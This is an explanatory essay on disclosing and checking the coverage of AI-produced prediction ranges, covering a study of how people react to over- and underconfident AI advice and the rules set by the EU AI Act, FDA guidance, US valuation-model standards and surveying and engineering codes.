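> HomeRange predicts this house's sale price if it sells within 90 days. The range is meant to contain the price 90% of the time. In 200 Marlow County sales from January to June 2026, 176 prices (88%) fell inside the range, 17 fell below it and 7 fell above it. Few of those houses cost over $1 million. The range doesn't account for interior damage or a sudden market change. It was last checked on September 1, 2026.

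How far to trust the 88% depends on the number of cases. With 176 hits in 200, true coverage could plausibly be from 83% to 92%, so the stated level of 90% may well be right. With 22 hits in 25, which is also 88%, true coverage could plausibly be from 69% to 97%.

Counting prices below the range separately from those above it shows a problem that isn't visible in the total. If the range were calibrated, with equal chances of a miss on each side, about 10 of the 200 prices would be below it. Instead there were 17, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A lender who relies on the lower end should therefore use a lower figure, but a buyer worried about the upper end has no reason to raise it.

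Readers can easily misuse the line about interior damage. Some of the 200 houses probably had damage that wasn't in the program's data, so the record already reflects this source of error. An owner who knows of no damage doesn't need to widen the range again, but one who knows about a damp basement should expect a lower price. The record may not cover a sudden market change, however. If prices were steady in the first half of 2026, none of the 200 sales tested the program in a falling market, so the 88% can't be used to predict how it would do in one.

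Other products need different details. A dosing program should describe the patients it was tested on and state that its range applies only to people who should take the drug. A snow load program should give the return period and any safety factor already included in the number. Some ranges, such as an auditor's range or many recommended doses, have no stated level, and their suppliers should say so. A chatbot's coverage varies so much by type of question that a single figure for all its answers would be nearly useless.

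### Telling people that an AI is miscalibrated

The most direct test of this kind of disclosure used confidence percentages, not ranges. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments, each with 126 people recruited online. For each of 40 photos, the first 10 of which were practice, participants decided whether the photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer.

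The AI was right 70% of the time, compared with about 65% for people on their own. For a third of the participants, its confidence averaged 70%, so it was calibrated on average. For the others it averaged 80% (overconfident) or 60% (underconfident).

In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were right. After the practice photos, they judged whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, which is no better than guessing among three options. Most thought the AI's confidence was appropriate.

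Before the practice photos in the second experiment, participants read that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During practice they learned whether each of their answers was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then correctly identified how it was miscalibrated. The table shows what participants did with the 30 photos that counted.

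| AI's confidence | Disclosure and feedback | Advice adopted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| Overconfident | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Underconfident | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Calibrated | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Overconfident | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Underconfident | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |

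These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, which the researchers later revised. The under-reliance rates look implausibly high, because people who adopted more than half of the advice and became more accurate can't have rejected 73% of the correct advice they disagreed with. The rate probably also counts correct advice that people already agreed with, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

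Without disclosure, the overconfident AI led people to follow more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. Both kinds of miscalibration roughly halved the benefit of having an AI, although the AI's answers were equally accurate in every group.

When the AI was overconfident, disclosure reduced over-reliance by about 10 percentage points but raised under-reliance by about 7, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was underconfident, disclosure made no clear difference to either. People in this group had learned that the AI was better than it seemed, but they didn't follow it significantly more often.

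The experiments can't rule out a useful effect of disclosure. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −2.4 to +4.0 points for its effect on accuracy with the overconfident AI. An effect at the upper end would recover most of the 4.7 points that people lost to overconfidence. The comparison is also less secure than the others because Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to the three AIs within each experiment, but didn't randomly assign them to one experiment or the other.

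### Why the warning didn't help more

The warnings should have led people to rely less on the overconfident AI and more on the underconfident one. Yet the two groups behaved almost identically after reading them, as the last two rows of the table show. Most people could tell whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident, but they seem to have treated either fault as a reason to trust its answers less.

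Their ratings support this interpretation. Both groups trusted the AI's answers less than people who had received no warning did, even though the answers were just as accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The wording may also have contributed. The statement's example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the actual one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would get 60%, which is below people's accuracy alone and a reason to ignore the advice. But the example for the underconfident AI also had a 20-point gap, which should have made people follow its advice too much, and they didn't. Participants had also seen the AI's accuracy on the practice photos,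 so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

A disclosure about a range can be more specific than the warnings in the experiment, which were like "These ranges are too narrow." For example, "To contain 90% of prices, these ranges need to be 1.5 times as wide" gives both the direction and the size of the correction. It also limits the criticism to the range's width, since the estimate in the middle may be sound. Li and colleagues didn't test such a statement, so it is unknown whether people would apply the correction.

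Similarly, showing people an adviser's past performance in Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies made them slightly more cautious, whether the adviser was a statistical model or a person guessing at random. It didn't weaken the persuasive effect of adding a range.

One reason may be that people deciding whether to follow a model that is typically off by five hits also need to know how far off they are themselves. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) helped people calibrate their confidence in their own answers. With this help, people performed better when working with an AI, and in some respects relied on the AI more rationally. A dosing program could do something similar by showing doctors, alongside its own record, how their past estimates compared with later blood levels.

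### Correcting the range before anyone sees it

Correcting the AI's confidence worked much better than warning people about it. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, people with the calibrated AI gained 4.7 points more in accuracy than people with the overconfident one. The difference was 4.5 points in the second experiment, where everyone knew how well calibrated their AI was. Both experiments assigned people to an AI at random, and both differences were statistically significant. Fregosi and colleagues found a larger gap with logic puzzles. By their measure, people relied on the AI appropriately in 47% of cases with calibrated labels and 25% with miscalibrated ones, but a calibrated label in that study always revealed whether the answer was right.

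A supplier who has enough past cases should therefore widen ranges that are too narrow, as the conformal adjustment does, instead of leaving the task to users. Li and colleagues also regard calibrated confidence as the fundamental solution, but they still think disclosure is necessary because many systems in use are miscalibrated and people assume they are well calibrated unless told otherwise.

The supplier should give the coverage of the ranges that users actually see, and announce any change in how it calculates them. This is more important when people correct the ranges, because the supplier and the user may both correct the same error. Suppose the supplier of the earlier valuation program, whose "80%" ranges contained only half of all sale prices, restores 80% coverage by widening them from $20,000 to $38,000 either side of the estimate. A lender who has read about the old problem then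 multiplies the width by 1.9 again. The resulting range extends $72,000 either side, nearly twice as wide as it should be, and contains more than 98% of prices.

Published coverage also lets outsiders check the correction. Li and colleagues warn that a developer could adjust an AI's confidence to influence users rather than inform them. A company that earns a commission on each house sale, for example, might prefer narrow ranges because they make sellers feel sure enough to list. Counting how many recent sale prices fell within their ranges would expose this, provided the company doesn't choose which sales to count.

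### Medical devices and high-risk AI

Li and colleagues call for regulation to improve calibration, but the main rules for AI in these fields mostly require general information about accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk to provide instructions that include "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" (European Commission, *Article 13*, text current as of July 27, 2026). The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people.

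The instructions must describe the human oversight measures that Article 14 of the Act requires, including technical measures that help users interpret the output. This information goes to deployers, the organizations and professionals that use the system, so a hospital would receive it but a patient might not.

Article 13 doesn't mention coverage. A supplier could report it as one of the metrics, but could also choose a measure that wouldn't reveal a range's faults. Suppose two valuation programs both have a median error of 7%, with normally distributed errors. One gives 80% ranges that extend 13.3% either side of the estimate and contain 80% of sale prices. The other gives "80%" ranges that extend only 5% either side and contain 37% of prices. By reporting median error, both suppliers could truthfully declare the same level of accuracy.

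General accuracy figures can still help a user spot the second program. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% range should extend about 1.9 times the median error on either side of the estimate, and a 90% range about 2.4 times. A range much narrower than this needs an explanation, such as unusually good data for that house.

The Act is general partly because it applies to so many kinds of system. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) points out that high-risk systems use very different techniques for very different purposes, which makes it hard to write criteria that are both general and useful. This difficulty is a weaker objection to a rule that applies only to systems that give ranges with a stated level, because coverage means the same thing for all of them, whatever technique they use.

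None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Annex I includes medical devices, so the later date is likely to apply to many dosing programs. A program that only estimates house prices or snow loads may not be high-risk.

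The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most detailed list of what to disclose. It recommends that a device's labeling explain what the output means and describe the validation data, including its source, the study sites and the sample size. The labeling should also report performance in important subgroups and all known limitations, such as training data that included few patients with a rare form of a disease. If users need to monitor the device's performance to use it safely, the labeling should explain how.

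This includes most of the items in the HomeRange disclosure, but not coverage. The draft's example metrics, such as sensitivity and specificity, are for devices that sort patients into categories. But the draft recommends a confidence interval for every performance estimate, so a manufacturer that chose to report coverage would be expected to give something like "88%, with a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 92%", not just "88%".

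The draft isn't binding, and the FDA's approach is still developing. *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an FDA research program that is working on suitable metrics for evaluating these devices and on how to quantify uncertainty. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

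The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts some decision-support software for doctors from US device regulation. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. That condition doesn't require measured coverage either. A doctor could understand why a program recommends 40 to 60 mg, and agree with the reasoning, without knowing how often the program's ranges have been right.

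### Valuations, surveying and engineering

The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), a rule issued by six US federal agencies, took effect on October 1, 2025. It requires mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages into securities to have policies designed to ensure "a high level of confidence" in the models' estimates. They must also protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with nondiscrimination laws.

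The rule attaches no number to "high level of confidence", although the phrase sounds statistical. A lender can decide what to measure in its random samples and doesn't have to publish the results. The rule applies only to certain decisions about mortgages and securities, so it doesn't cover the estimate an owner sees on a property website or a lender's use of a model to monitor existing loans.

One commenter asked the agencies for standardized confidence scores and reporting formats, and another wanted set standards for testing, validation and confidence. Most commenters preferred flexibility, and the agencies agreed because they thought that lenders differ in size and risk and that detailed rules would soon be out of date.

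That argument is stronger against rules about how to build a model than against a rule about reporting results. A lender can count how many sale prices fell inside the model's ranges no matter how the technology changes. Without a common measure, lenders still cannot compare different vendors' confidence scores directly.

A better objection is that small lenders have too few sales to test coverage. One commenter made the same point about discrimination testing at small credit unions. A credit union with ten sales a year would usually fail to detect ranges that are far too narrow. The agencies accept that independent testing organizations could help lenders comply. Such an organization could pool sales from many lenders and publish coverage by region and price.

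Surveyors have stricter duties to keep records. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) is the global AI standard of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body for people who value and manage property. RICS confirms that the standard has applied to all members and regulated firms since March 9, 2026.

The standard covers AI output that has a material impact on a surveying service. A named, qualified surveyor must take responsibility for a written decision on whether the output is reliable, and the decision must include any assumptions and concerns. For automated or high-volume work, firms can check random samples at regular intervals instead. Firms must tell clients in writing, before using AI, when and why they will use it. If a client asks, they must also explain the system's limitations and their decisions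 about its reliability.

Even so, a firm can comply without knowing how often a program's ranges contain the sale price. Before buying an AI system, it must ask the supplier about the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, but the minimum list of questions doesn't include the accuracy of the output. Accurate training data doesn't guarantee that the ranges are wide enough. The firm must record how far it has tested the system in practice, and that record is a natural place to state how often the ranges contained the sale price. The surveyor could also work this out from the random samples by waiting for each sale and checking whether the price fell within the range.

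Structural engineers have broader professional duties. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the US requires members to work only within their competence and not to sign plans prepared outside their direction and control. An engineer who signs a roof design that relies on an AI's snow load therefore can't pass the responsibility to the software. But the code has no specific test for a predicted range and doesn't require a software supplier to provide a record.

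An engineering firm can still require that record before buying the software. It could ask how many of the program's last 200 ranges for similar sites contained the load later measured there, and how many loads were above the upper end. If the supplier has never checked, the firm should treat the stated level as untested and take its design load from the building code.
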